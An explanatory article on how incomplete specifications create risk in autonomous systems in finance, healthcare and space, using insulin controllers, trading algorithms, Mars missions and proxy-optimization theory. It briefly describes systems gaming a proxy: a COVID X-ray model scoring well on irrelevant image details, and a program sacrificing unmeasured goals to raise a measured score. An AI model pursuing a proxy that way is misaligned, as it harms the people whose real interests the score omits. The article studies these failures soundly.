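# Autonomous systems in finance, healthcare and space: how incomplete specifications cause deployment risk

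## What these systems do and what a specification contains

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Trading firms use such systems to buy and sell, people with diabetes wear them to dose insulin, and space agencies fly them on rovers and satellites. A system's specification is the set of decisions its designers make before it starts work about its goal, the limits it must respect, the assumptions it uses about how the world will behave, and what it should do when it cannot continue. An incomplete specification omits something that matters to the outcome or leaves it to a default that nobody examined. Because no person reviews each action, the system can act before anyone notices the gap. The result can be a large trading loss, an injured patient or a lost spacecraft.

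Many machines act without approval but fall outside this definition because they don't choose their actions. An older insulin pump, for example, is only automated. It delivers insulin at the rate a doctor programmed, say 0.8 units an hour, even when the wearer's glucose is dangerously low or high. A dose calculator on a phone only advises, because the wearer has to accept the dose it calculates before anything happens. A pump becomes part of an autonomous system when it is connected to a glucose sensor and a program sets each dose from the readings. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes automated systems, which run an engineered sequence that cannot change, from autonomous systems, which govern their own course of action.

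NASA's Perseverance rover has used software both to advise engineers and to act without their approval of each step. Generative AI planned two of the rover's drives, the second on 10 December 2025, in what NASA (2026) describes as demonstrations for route planning. The AI was an adviser in that role, because engineers on Earth check a rover's commands before sending them. Perseverance also has onboard navigation software that chooses its own way through difficult ground, without anyone approving each turn. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) credit this software with helping the rover climb out of Jezero Crater and cross the terrain beyond.

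Autonomy also comes in degrees. A framework by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues summarise, splits a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out, and grades each stage from 1 (a person does everything) to 10 (the computer does everything). A system can have different grades for different stages. For example, most commercial insulin systems set the background dose by themselves but rely on the wearer to enter meals, which is why manufacturers call them "hybrid".

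### The four parts, in an insulin pump

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, a small computer sets a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube into the body. The system makes about 288 dosing decisions a day. The numbers below are illustrative, and real controllers are more elaborate but have the same parts.

The **objective** is the quantity or goal the system tries to achieve. For the pump it might be to hold glucose near a target $G^*$ of 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). At each step $t$ the controller looks for the dose that makes this sum smallest:

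$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(\hat{G}_{t+k} - G^*\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{G}_{t+k}$ is the glucose level the controller forecasts $k$ steps ahead, and $N$ is the number of steps it looks ahead.

A **constraint** is a limit the system must respect regardless of the objective. The pump needs one because forecasts of 60 and 160, which are equally far from 110, add the same amount to $J$ but pose different risks to the wearer. A level of 160 is ordinary after a meal, while 60 is hypoglycaemia, which causes confusion and, if glucose keeps falling, seizures or unconsciousness. So the designers prohibit insulin while the forecast is below 70 and cap each dose at a fixed maximum. They could also make $J$ penalize low forecasts more heavily, but unlike a constraint, a penalty can be outweighed by enough improvement elsewhere in the sum.

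The forecasts come from the **environment model**, the system's representation of how the world behaves and responds to its actions. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers this wearer's glucose by 40 mg/dL over several hours, and the sensor reads 190. Glucose is 80 above the target, so it would take two units to reach it. But the wearer took insulin with lunch, and 1.5 units of that have yet to act. They will lower glucose by 60, so the correct dose is half a unit. A controller whose model left out the lunch insulin would give the full two units, and the combined 3.5 units would take glucose to 190 − 3.5 × 40 = 50 mg/dL.

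The 70 mg/dL rule would not prevent this, because the controller applies the rule to its forecast, which omits the lunch insulin and is well above the limit at 110. Any constraint that relies on the environment model can fail when the model is wrong. Commercial controllers do track insulin that has yet to act, but they miss some other causes of falling glucose.

The **fallback** is what the system does when it detects that it cannot continue normally. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump might sound an alarm and return to the fixed hourly rate that a clinician programmed, which is the scripted automation of the older device. Switching the pump off would not be a safe fallback, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine and the moment. A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions,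 but a lander cannot do so halfway through its descent.

### What is in use in late 2026

The oldest and most common autonomous system in finance is the order-execution algorithm. If a pension fund offered two million shares at once, it would push down the price it receives, so it passes the order to a program that splits it into many small orders and chooses the time, size and exchange for each. The objective is often to match the day's volume-weighted average price. A typical constraint caps the program's share of all trading in the stock. The environment model forecasts how much others will trade and how far the program's own orders will move the price. Firms leave these decisions to a program because prices on an electronic exchange can change many times in the roughly quarter of a second that a person needs to react.

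Newer trading agents built on language models read news and company filings and place orders through a broker's software. They take seconds or longer to respond, which is slow by the standards of an exchange, but they can follow more companies for more hours than one investor could. The brokerage Robinhood already has accounts for customers' agents. The specification for these agents is also different, since part of it is an instruction in ordinary English and much of the rest is whatever the model absorbed in training, which nobody wrote down as a specification.

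Healthcare providers delegate decisions to automated systems mainly because there are too few clinicians. No clinic could make 288 insulin dosing decisions a day for each patient with type 1 diabetes, so patients and their families managed dosing themselves before delivery was automated. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issues a result without a clinician interpreting the image. People with diabetes need this check regularly, and many live far from an eye specialist. The system decides only whether to refer the patient, but if it wrongly decides not to, the error can go unnoticed until the next check. A pilot in Utah goes further by letting software renew some prescriptions.

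Missions to Mars need autonomy because of the distance. A radio signal takes roughly four to twenty-four minutes to reach Mars (Brown, 2026, *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*), so people write and check a rover's plan a day ahead and the rover carries it out alone. A landing is over before help could arrive from Earth. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) also describes the descent planned for Mars Polar Lander, which was to enter the atmosphere at 6,900 metres per second and touch down five minutes later at 2.5 metres per second. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, a signal and its reply take about eight minutes. Lunar landers have a far shorter signal delay but still fly their own final descent.

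Since May 2016, NASA's Curiosity rover has carried AEGIS, software that picks scientific targets without waiting for a command from Earth. It searches the rover's navigation images for rocks that match criteria scientists have set, then points a laser instrument at the best match. Perseverance now has the same capability. Brown reports that in its first four years on Curiosity, AEGIS hit the kind of material the scientists were after in over 93 percent of its attempts. Aiming blind, at ground nobody had seen yet, the team had managed this only about 24 percent of the time. These figures measure how well AEGIS finds what the scientists asked for, so overlooking a remarkable rock that fits none of their criteria would not count as a miss. The stakes are low because a bad choice wastes only a few laser shots.

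Perseverance has also had an onboard planner with a wider job since 5 October 2023. People used to predict how long each activity would take and how much power it would use, and predictions with wide safety margins leave time and energy unused. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025), which runs the rover, describes this as the productivity challenge behind the planner. The software revises the schedule when temperatures or the battery depart from expectations, or when an activity fails or ends early or late (JPL, 2025). In the planner's written specification, operators mark activities as mandatory or optional and set the minimum and maximum battery charge, the charge that must remain at the end of the plan, and a limit on data (JPL, 2025). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's science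 productivity by more than 10 percent. It was first used seven years after development began.

Satellites near Earth have little signal delay, but their operators still delegate decisions to onboard software because a satellite is in contact with a ground station for only part of each orbit and some opportunities are over in a minute. In July 2025 the small satellite CogniSAT-6 photographed the ground 500 kilometres ahead, analysed the picture on board and turned to take a better one of a chosen spot, with no human involved, according to *Missions*, a web page by Ubotica, which supplied the software. A satellite at orbital speed covers that distance in little more than a minute. Near the equator, the Earth's rotation moves the ground about 30 kilometres sideways in that time, so software whose environment model omits the rotation would aim the camera at the wrong place.

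Ubotica has since moved to scheduling. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reported a demonstration in November 2026. Ubotica has also announced trials, starting with six spacecraft, in which one satellite's discovery redirects others.

Attitude control, the task of keeping a satellite pointed the right way, is an old form of onboard autonomy. Engineers normally write the control rules by hand, but *LeLaR*, a 2025 paper on a University of Würzburg project, reports the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller. The controller is a neural network that learned by trial and error, entirely in simulation, before it controlled the InnoCube satellite (*LeLaR*, 2025).

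Brown argues that nearly every autonomous system flying in space today is a narrow fix for a physical limit such as delay or bandwidth, and that in AEGIS the geologists supplied most of the intelligence beforehand. That seems right for AEGIS, but somewhat less so for a planner that rearranges a rover's whole day. A narrow task leaves a specification less to cover, but it also means the rover can't supply anything the geologists left out.

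### Faults that are not omissions

When an autonomous system does harm, an incomplete specification is only one of the possible causes. One way to test for it is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if everything had followed the specification exactly. If so, the specification omitted something; otherwise, the fault lies elsewhere.

If the insulin pump's designers never considered exercise and the wearer's glucose drops during a long run, the specification has an omission, and code that followed it exactly would still fail. If the specification requires insulin to stop when forecast glucose is below 70 and a programmer types 7, the specification is right and the code departs from it. A kinked tube that blocks the insulin is a hardware failure. Systems that learn can fail in one more way, by learning something other than what their designers specified. For example, a controller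 trained on simulated patients who eat at all hours might still pick up the habit of dosing at noon, although neither the objective nor the simulation called for it.

That last distinction is less clear than the others, because a training simulator is itself an environment model. If a satellite with a trained controller wobbled because of its flexible antenna, the specification would be incomplete if the simulator had left out the antenna, but the fault would be in the learning if the simulator had included it and the network had failed to learn its effect. Engineers can inspect the simulator to find out which happened. It is doubtful that anyone could determine this for a trading agent that learned about markets from an enormous body of text.

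Distinguishing these faults matters in testing because testers can find a mismatch between code and a written requirement, but have nothing to compare the code with when the requirement does not exist.

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 involved a mismatch that could have been found. The spacecraft turned by changing the speed of internal flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array kept adding momentum to the wheels, so small thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out where the spacecraft was going.

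The interface document for that file required impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds, but the program wrote it in pound-force-seconds, each equal to 4.45 newton-seconds. The navigation software therefore counted each push at about 22 percent of its real strength. The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, which multiplied the error. The navigators had aimed to pass Mars at an altitude of 226 kilometres on the first approach. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. Later calculations with the correct units put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, below the 80-kilometre minimum the spacecraft could survive.

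NASA's investigation board found that the interface specification defined the units but "was not followed". The software aboard the spacecraft correctly made the same calculation in metric units. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the specification, and that the board found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. If the program had followed the specification, the navigators would have had the right numbers. People on Earth were doing the navigating, so this was hardly a failure of autonomy.

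Space Daily's *NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999* (2026) reports that the receiving software did not check its input. Such a check might well have saved the mission, but it would have been a second safeguard against the breach of an existing requirement. There were other chances to catch the error. Within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong, but they could measure velocity directly only along the line of sight to Earth, and most of the thrust pointed across it. The spacecraft was also sending back its own, correct figures for the velocity changes, but the navigation team did not know this until long after launch.

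The same mission did have an omission in its fallback plan. The plan included an emergency manoeuvre that could have raised the orbiter's path shortly before arrival, and the team discussed using it. But NASA's board found that nobody had completed the analysis, tests or procedures for a safety emergency, and the arrival sequence already running on board left no time to send the commands and check the result.

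## Why a complete specification cannot be written for an open environment

With more time and staff, the Mars Climate Orbiter team could have prepared its emergency manoeuvre properly. Extra work closes many gaps like this one, but it cannot close every gap when a system operates in an open environment, where conditions can arise that the designers did not list. A hospital ward, a stock exchange and the surface of Mars are open environments. Chess is a closed environment because its rules determine every legal position, even if there are far too many to write down.

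### What an action depends on

Suppose the designers of an insulin pump specify that a dose lowers the wearer's glucose. That is true unless the reservoir is empty, the tube is kinked, the needle has come out or the insulin has spoiled. It may also be untrue if the wearer is drinking cola. The designers can add each exception as they think of it, but someone can always think of another. Nobody can list all the conditions that have to hold for an action to work, which computer scientists call the qualification problem.

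*Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) describes how the problem arose as soon as researchers tried to express common sense in logic. A rowboat will get someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A rule that covered all these conditions would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy also imagines asking someone to solve a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The listener suggests using a bridge upstream, since the puzzle never rules one out, and then a helicopter. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

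McCarthy's remedy is to let the program assume that the only things that can prevent an action are those that follow from the facts it already has. For the pump, the rule might be:

$$\forall z\;\neg\,\mathrm{prevents}(z,\mathrm{dose},s)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{lower}(\mathrm{glucose},\mathrm{result}(\mathrm{dose},s))$$

If no $z$ prevents the dose from working in situation $s$, glucose is lower in the resulting situation. Suppose the program checks for empty reservoirs, kinked tubes and loose needles, finds none, and concludes that the dose will work. If the pump spent the afternoon in a hot car and the insulin has spoiled, the conclusion is wrong, even though the program applied its rule correctly. Once someone adds the facts about heat and the car, the program withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new fact never overturns something already proved.

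This lets the program proceed without a full list, but it does not supply the missing entries. McCarthy notes that the conclusion is correct only if the program took all the relevant facts into account. The reasoning works in a puzzle, where everyone agrees that there are no hidden bridges, but it produces only a guess on a real riverbank.

Most engineers today would use probabilities instead. McCarthy objected that people don't normally consider the bridge or the sea monster at all, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This objection is weaker now because designers can reserve, say, 1 percent for "something else", but that figure doesn't identify the unforeseen event or the dose the pump should deliver if it happens.

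### What an action changes

The effects of an action are as hard to list as its preconditions. Insulin lowers glucose, but it also moves potassium from the blood into cells. If glucose dips, the wearer may feel hungry and eat, which raises glucose and prompts the controller to give more insulin. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) defines the ramification problem as that of handling such indirect effects, which an action's description omits but which follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on one another.

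Thielscher's definition suggests that designers can shorten the work by writing the general laws once and having the program derive the indirect effects. A single law about insulin and potassium then covers every kind of dose, but someone still has to know that law and include it. The engineers of Mars Climate Orbiter knew that its thruster firings would push it off its path, so the navigators had a file on the effect, though they misread it. If the engineers had not thought of the effect, there would have been no file.

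A specification must also cover what each action does not change. A spacecraft with 100 commands and 500 facts about its state could need 50,000 statements, such as that turning the camera does not change the amount of fuel. Logicians call this the frame problem, and the usual workaround is to assume that everything stays the same unless the specification lists a change. This assumption is nearly always right, and every large system needs something like it. But when the specification omits a real effect, the system predicts no change. For example, a controller that models potassium but not its link to insulin will predict steady potassium after every insulin dose.

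### More combinations than anyone can check

Even when the list of conditions is fixed, the number of combinations grows quickly with the list's length. A dosing rule that depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions (has the wearer eaten, exercised, taken a steroid and so on) has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. A clinician who checked one a minute for eight hours every working day would need almost nine years to check them all. Each additional condition doubles the total. The right dose also depends on what happened earlier, as in the lunch insulin example. If the same 20 conditions an hour ago matter too, there are $2^{40}$ combinations, about 1.1 trillion.

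The rule is easier to write than these figures suggest. One line that stops insulin whenever glucose is below 70 determines what to do in half of the million combinations. Many of the conditions also have little to do with each other. If problems came only from pairs of conditions, testers would have 190 pairs to cover, each with four settings, and a single test covers one setting of every pair. But testing pairs can miss problems that involve three or four conditions together. If someone runs in the afternoon, drinks in the evening and skips supper, their glucose may fall dangerously low overnight, because exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin and alcohol stops the liver from releasing glucose normally.

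Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, identify this exponential growth as one source of unpredictability, alongside new objects, properties and events that appear after the design is finished. These additions are probably the worse problem. The figure of 1,048,576 depends on ending the list at 20 conditions. If a new drug that affects glucose comes onto the market, it is a twenty-first condition, and a perfect score on the first twenty doesn't show whether the system can handle it.

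Foreseeing a situation doesn't always help engineers specify what a system should do. Harel and colleagues consider a robot that parks cars, and ask what it should do if a person chases it, shouting at it to stop. Engineers can easily imagine this happening, but it is much harder to specify which shouts the robot should obey.

### What people want and what they can state

A computer can test a dosing rule on a million simulated cases, but it can't grade the outcomes until someone defines what counts as a good result. People often know what they want but can't state it in a form a machine can use.

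Rules written for human operators are hard to turn into exact specifications for autonomous systems. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to do this. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and a driving examiner decides what that means on the day. Researchers at Mobileye, a driving technology company, replaced the phrase with five rules and exact definitions, including a formula for the minimum safe distance between cars. Critics replied that the rules ensure that the car does not *cause* an accident, but not that it avoids one. "Reasonable care" covers both. Aviation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and a project to check an uncrewed aircraft against them put only three short passages into formal logic.

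*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) notes that experts who read medical images have never fully codified what they do. Developers therefore tend to require that a system agree with the experts' past decisions. A system can meet that requirement without learning to recognise illness. The paper cites software for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that scored well by exploiting image details unrelated to the disease.

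The argument so far assumes that everyone involved has the same intention. A pump has a single overnight glucose target, but a child's parents may want 140 because they fear a seizure, while the child's doctor wants 110 to limit long-term damage to the eyes and kidneys. A target of 125 is a compromise that neither asked for, and more careful wording won't remove the disagreement. If the manufacturer ships the pump set to 110 and nobody discusses it, the doctor's target applies by default. Some conflicts cannot be resolved even in principle. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that several common definitions of fairness contradict each other, so no system can satisfy them all.

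### How contracts cope with the same gaps

People have long relied on what economists call incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every possible situation. They are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, lawyers charge for each extra clause, and some conditions would be impossible to prove in court.

Incomplete contracts still work because law, professional custom and common sense fill the gaps. Suppose a pension fund hires a human broker to sell two million shares by the end of the day, and the exchange suspends trading until ten minutes before the close. The contract doesn't mention suspensions, so the broker phones the client or does what other brokers would do, rather than selling everything in the last ten minutes. If the broker and the client end up in a dispute, a court can supply the term they would reasonably have been expected to agree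 to.

An order-execution algorithm has only the part of a human broker's background knowledge that its designers wrote in. If it is told to finish by the close and has no other limits, it will try to sell all the remaining shares in ten minutes. A court may later decide who should bear the loss, but the shares will already have been sold. A machine therefore needs some substitute for the broker's background knowledge, and several AI researchers aim to build a system that can connect a short instruction with the customs and laws that people would read into it.

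*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) argues that nobody can write if-then rules in advance that provably produce good behaviour, just as legislators cannot predict every case that a statute will meet. Legal standards help in cases that rules do not cover. For example, a financial adviser's duty to act in the client's interest is a standard that applies even to situations nobody had thought of when the duty arose, while a rule such as a speed limit covers only speed. As a substitute for a complete specification, Nay proposes using court opinions and other legal records to teach AI systems how people apply such standards.

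This is now plausible for trading agents built on language models, which have already learned a great deal of law and custom from text. Such an agent might well pause after the suspension and ask. It is harder to see what would fill this role in an insulin controller, which has no language. Other methods try instead to learn missing preferences from people's choices or corrections. The comparison also overstates how well contracts work. Courts fill gaps slowly, expensively and usually after the damage is done. They can order one party to pay another, which is a fair remedy for a bad trade but a poor one for a brain injury.

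### Side effects

Many of the things a specification leaves out are unintended effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur alongside the intended ones when a system operates in the open world. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that treated a sleeping woman's hair as dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia, and the designers presumably had not expected customers to be lying on the floor.

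A system can fail even when its objective is a good one. In Boston, self-driving cars were programmed not to hit obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls that would not move. The programming did not account for the fact that a bird will usually fly off if a car edges forward, and the developers later added this.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties.

| Property | What it describes |
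|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the effect is, from mild to safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Whether the system or anyone else can undo it |
| Avoidability | Whether the system can do its task without causing it |
| Frequency | Whether it is common or rare |
| Stochasticity | Whether it always follows from the same conditions or only sometimes |
| Observability | Whether the system can detect it fully, partly or not at all |
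| Exclusivity | Whether it prevents the system from finishing its task |

Their own examples come mostly from cars and household robots, so the cases below are illustrations.

Errors are much easier to reverse in some of the three sectors than in others. A fund can often buy back shares that its program should not have sold, at some cost. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, but sugar will counteract it if the patient gets some in time. A satellite that burns propellant on an unnecessary manoeuvre permanently loses that propellant and part of its working life.

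A system may fail to detect a harmful effect, or it may detect the effect without any information that it is bad. An insulin controller cannot measure potassium, so it cannot detect a fall in potassium. An execution algorithm does record the falling price as it sells, but it treats the price as an ordinary input unless the specification penalizes the fall.

Exclusivity probably matters most for finding gaps before they cause harm. Testers notice a side effect that stops the task, but they may miss one that occurs while the task still succeeds. Suppose an algorithm has to match the day's average price for the two million shares, and its own selling pushes that average from $50.00 down to $49.80. If it sells at $49.80, it meets its objective exactly, but the fund receives $400,000 less than it would have at $50.00.

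A problem's average frequency across all users can mislead, because it hides the few who meet the problem constantly. A specification gap involving long-distance running hardly shows up among insulin pump users as a whole, but a marathon runner meets it every other day. Some problems are also unavoidable. A lander's exhaust always throws up dust during a Moon landing, so the designers have to decide how much dust is acceptable, and they may have to weigh it against things measured in different units, such as fuel or the risk of tipping over.

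Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are bad enough to need fixing but not bad enough to take the product off the market. Their conjecture seems plausible, since companies test hardest for the disasters they can imagine.

### Leaving things out is normal

If every specification is incomplete, incompleteness alone can't be what makes a system dangerous. Insulin pumps, execution algorithms and rovers all run on specifications that leave out nearly everything about the world, and most days nothing goes wrong. A specification also has to leave out detail to be usable, just as a rover's map has to be smaller and less detailed than the ground it covers.

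Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a case in which an omission caused trouble without hurting anyone. Engineers used software to check the specification of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream. The check reported a fault that the pump did not have, because the specification omitted knowledge that would have ruled the fault out. To remove the false alarm, the engineers had to write a "much more complex" specification. That took effort, and a longer specification is harder for the next engineer to read. The same kind of gap can also lead a check to pass a pump that has a real fault.

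The other case concerns a warehouse robot. Its specification required that the robot never hit a wall, and engineers gave this to a program that builds controllers automatically from specifications. The specification left out the fact that walls stay still, which a person would have assumed. The program therefore had to allow for walls that move and strike the robot, and it reported that no controller could meet the requirement. Once the engineers added the assumption that walls cannot move, the program found a solution. That assumption is also a simplification, since warehouses have sliding doors and partitions, but it is reasonable for most of the building. The original omission meant only that no controller was built, which is about the safest result an incomplete specification can have.

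Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the point more exactly. Their paper is about far larger disasters, but this part of it applies just as well to a pump. Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans that a system could follow. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the score that people would give plan $\pi$ by their own stated standards, and $G_S(\pi)$ the score that the specification gives it. The two can differ without consequence. If

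$$G_S(\pi) = a\,G_H(\pi) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ for every plan, both scores rank the plans in the same order and the system chooses as people would. A specification that ignores the cost of the pump's battery is like this, provided that every dosing plan drains the battery equally. The specification has a defect that matters when at least one of its top-scoring plans falls outside $\Pi_H$, the set of plans that people would accept:

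$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} G_S(\pi) \not\subseteq \Pi_H$$

Even then, the system may never carry out the bad plan. It may choose another plan that ranks equally high, it may lack the permission that the bad plan requires, or a safeguard may block the bad plan.

Sienicki and Sienicki also give a limit on the damage. If the specification's score for every plan is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the plan with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With scores out of 100 and an error of at most 3, the system might overrate its chosen plan by 3 points and underrate the best plan by 3, for a loss of 6. This limit is reassuring only if designers can establish that the error is that small for *every* plan, including the ones nobody tried, and they can seldom do that in an open environment. A plan can also score well on average even if, in rare cases, someone dies.

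### When an omission does harm

The harmless cases show what has to be true of the harmful ones. The assumption about walls is safe as long as no wall moves. Ignoring the battery is safe because it makes no difference to the choice of dose. And a safeguard can block a plan that should never have come out on top. An omission therefore does harm when three conditions hold together:

- The omitted factor occurs.
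- The action that the system chooses depends on the factor or affects it.
- Nothing stops the action in time.

"Depends on" refers to the preconditions that a specification leaves out (the qualification problem), and "affects" refers to the effects it leaves out (the ramification problem). Doing nothing, such as withholding insulin, counts as an action here.

A pump's specification can safely ignore weightlessness, which its wearers will not experience, and the colour of their clothes, which does not affect the dose. The forgotten lunch insulin from the earlier example meets all three conditions if nobody intervenes. The wearer took it, the correct dose depended on it, and the rule against dosing below 70 did not block the dose. If an alarm had sounded as her glucose fell and she had drunk juice, the same omission would have caused only an unpleasant half hour.

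The conditions can also be written as a probability for each decision:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{occurs}) \times P(\text{matters} \mid \text{occurs}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{occurs and matters})$$

Suppose an omitted factor is present in one dosing decision in 1,000 and makes the dose dangerously wrong in one in ten of those cases, and the safeguards miss one in 20 of those dangerous doses. One decision in 200,000 would then lead to a harmful dose. At 288 decisions a day, each wearer would receive a harmful dose about once every two years, and 100,000 wearers would together receive about 144 a day.

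The figure of one in 20 is the most doubtful, because it must measure how well the safeguards work when the omission matters. A safeguard that relies on the same environment model may be useless in those cases, as the 70 rule was against the forgotten lunch insulin. If every safeguard on the pump failed this way, harmful doses would be 20 times as common.

Designers can estimate all three terms only for omissions they have thought of. For the rest, they do not know how often the factor occurs or whether it matters, so they can only work on stopping the action, which is possible without knowing the cause. For example, a fixed cap on insulin per hour would limit the damage whether the cause was a forgotten lunch or a drug that has not been invented yet.

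## When the objective is a stand-in for what people want

Designers who can't state everything people want usually give the system a measurable substitute, called a proxy. The average price in a share sale is a proxy for a good sale, and agreement with past experts is a proxy for a correct diagnosis. A bad plan can score highest on a proxy even when the proxy ranks most plans sensibly.

### How pursuing a proxy can help and then harm

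In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when pursuing a proxy is bound to end badly. They model the world as $L$ attributes that people value, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. People's true utility, $U(s)$, rises with every attribute. The attributes share a limit, $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the system reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.

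The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The system changes the world gradually, stays within the limit, and continues until the proxy is as high as it can go. The designers know nothing else about how it will behave.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and raise its score. Reaching the lowest value isn't always bad for people, since it may be tolerable or the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss.

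Their second theorem says when people must lose. It concerns the states that are possible and also give people at least some level of utility $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

The theorem requires this set to be compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a result that is either impossible or bad. Under that condition, for any $u$, however low, pursuing the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, there is a proxy that the system can pursue to the end while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

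Among the states that give people at least $u$, which form a compact set, some state $s^*$ has the highest proxy score. Slightly lowering an omitted attribute of $s^*$ to raise one that the proxy counts produces a state that is still possible and scores higher. The system will therefore eventually exceed the score of $s^*$, and any state that does so gives people less than $u$. The argument doesn't depend on how the system searches, so a better search method doesn't help.

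A small example has the same structure. A program divides 30 hours of nursing time on a ward between giving medicines, arranging discharges and talking with patients. True utility is

$$U = \ln s_1 + \ln s_2 + \ln s_3$$

The logarithm makes each extra hour on a task worth less than the one before, and makes it unacceptable to neglect any task completely. The hospital records medicines and discharges but not conversations, so the proxy is $\ln s_1 + \ln s_2$.

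| Medicines, discharges, talking (hours) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 20 | 3.22 | 6.21 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 14, 14, 2 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 14.9, 14.9, 0.2 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

At the start, an extra hour on medicines adds about 1/5 to utility and an hour less of talking subtracts only about 1/20, so the program raises utility by moving hours away from talking. Utility peaks at (10, 10, 10), where an extra hour adds the same amount whichever task it goes to. Moving more hours after that lowers utility. At about (13.7, 13.7, 2.7), patients are no better off than at the start, although the program has collected 91 percent of the possible proxy gain. Pursuing the remaining 9 percent can reduce utility by any amount, because the logarithm falls without limit as talking time approaches zero.

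A manager who watched only the proxy would keep seeing improvement as the real outcome fell. A trial that ended at (10, 10, 10) would also mislead her, because up to that point the program would have raised both the proxy and the real outcome.

Choosing different attributes for the proxy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the proxy included, the service eventually left people worse off than at the start.

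### When the model does not predict harm

The theorem depends on attributes competing for a shared resource. Suppose volunteers do the talking, so those 20 hours cannot go to anything else, and the program has 10 hours to divide between medicines and discharges. If it starts at (2, 8, 20), it moves to (5, 5, 20), which raises utility from 5.77 to 6.21, and then stops. Talking time could still fall by accident, but the program gains nothing by reducing it. Improving one attribute can even improve another. If patients who get their medicines on time are also more comfortable, optimizing a proxy that counts only medicines improves their comfort too.

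It also matters that each extra hour is worth less than the last. If an hour on medicines or discharges were always worth twice an hour of talking, utility would be $2s_1 + 2s_2 + s_3$. It would rise from 40 at (5, 5, 20) to 60 at (15, 15, 0), and the program would be right to end all conversation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with a ratio that they call sensitivity:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

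It measures how much utility people gain for each unit of the shared resource spent on attribute $i$. The theorem's condition holds if, for every attribute, this ratio never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. $U$ and $C$ must also each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the amount of the resource needed per unit increase in an attribute must never fall below some positive minimum.

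A high enough minimum for the omitted attribute prevents the worst outcome. If the hospital guarantees five hours of talking, the program ends at (12.5, 12.5, 5) with a utility of 6.66, below the peak but above the start. But the hospital can't guarantee talking unless someone thinks of it first.

The theorem also concerns where the process ends, and people may stop it sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivity is safe to pursue for a short distance, after which people should choose the attributes again. In the ward example, those attributes are medicines and discharges until the ward reaches (10, 10, 10), so the original proxy was the right one up to that point. People should then switch the program off.

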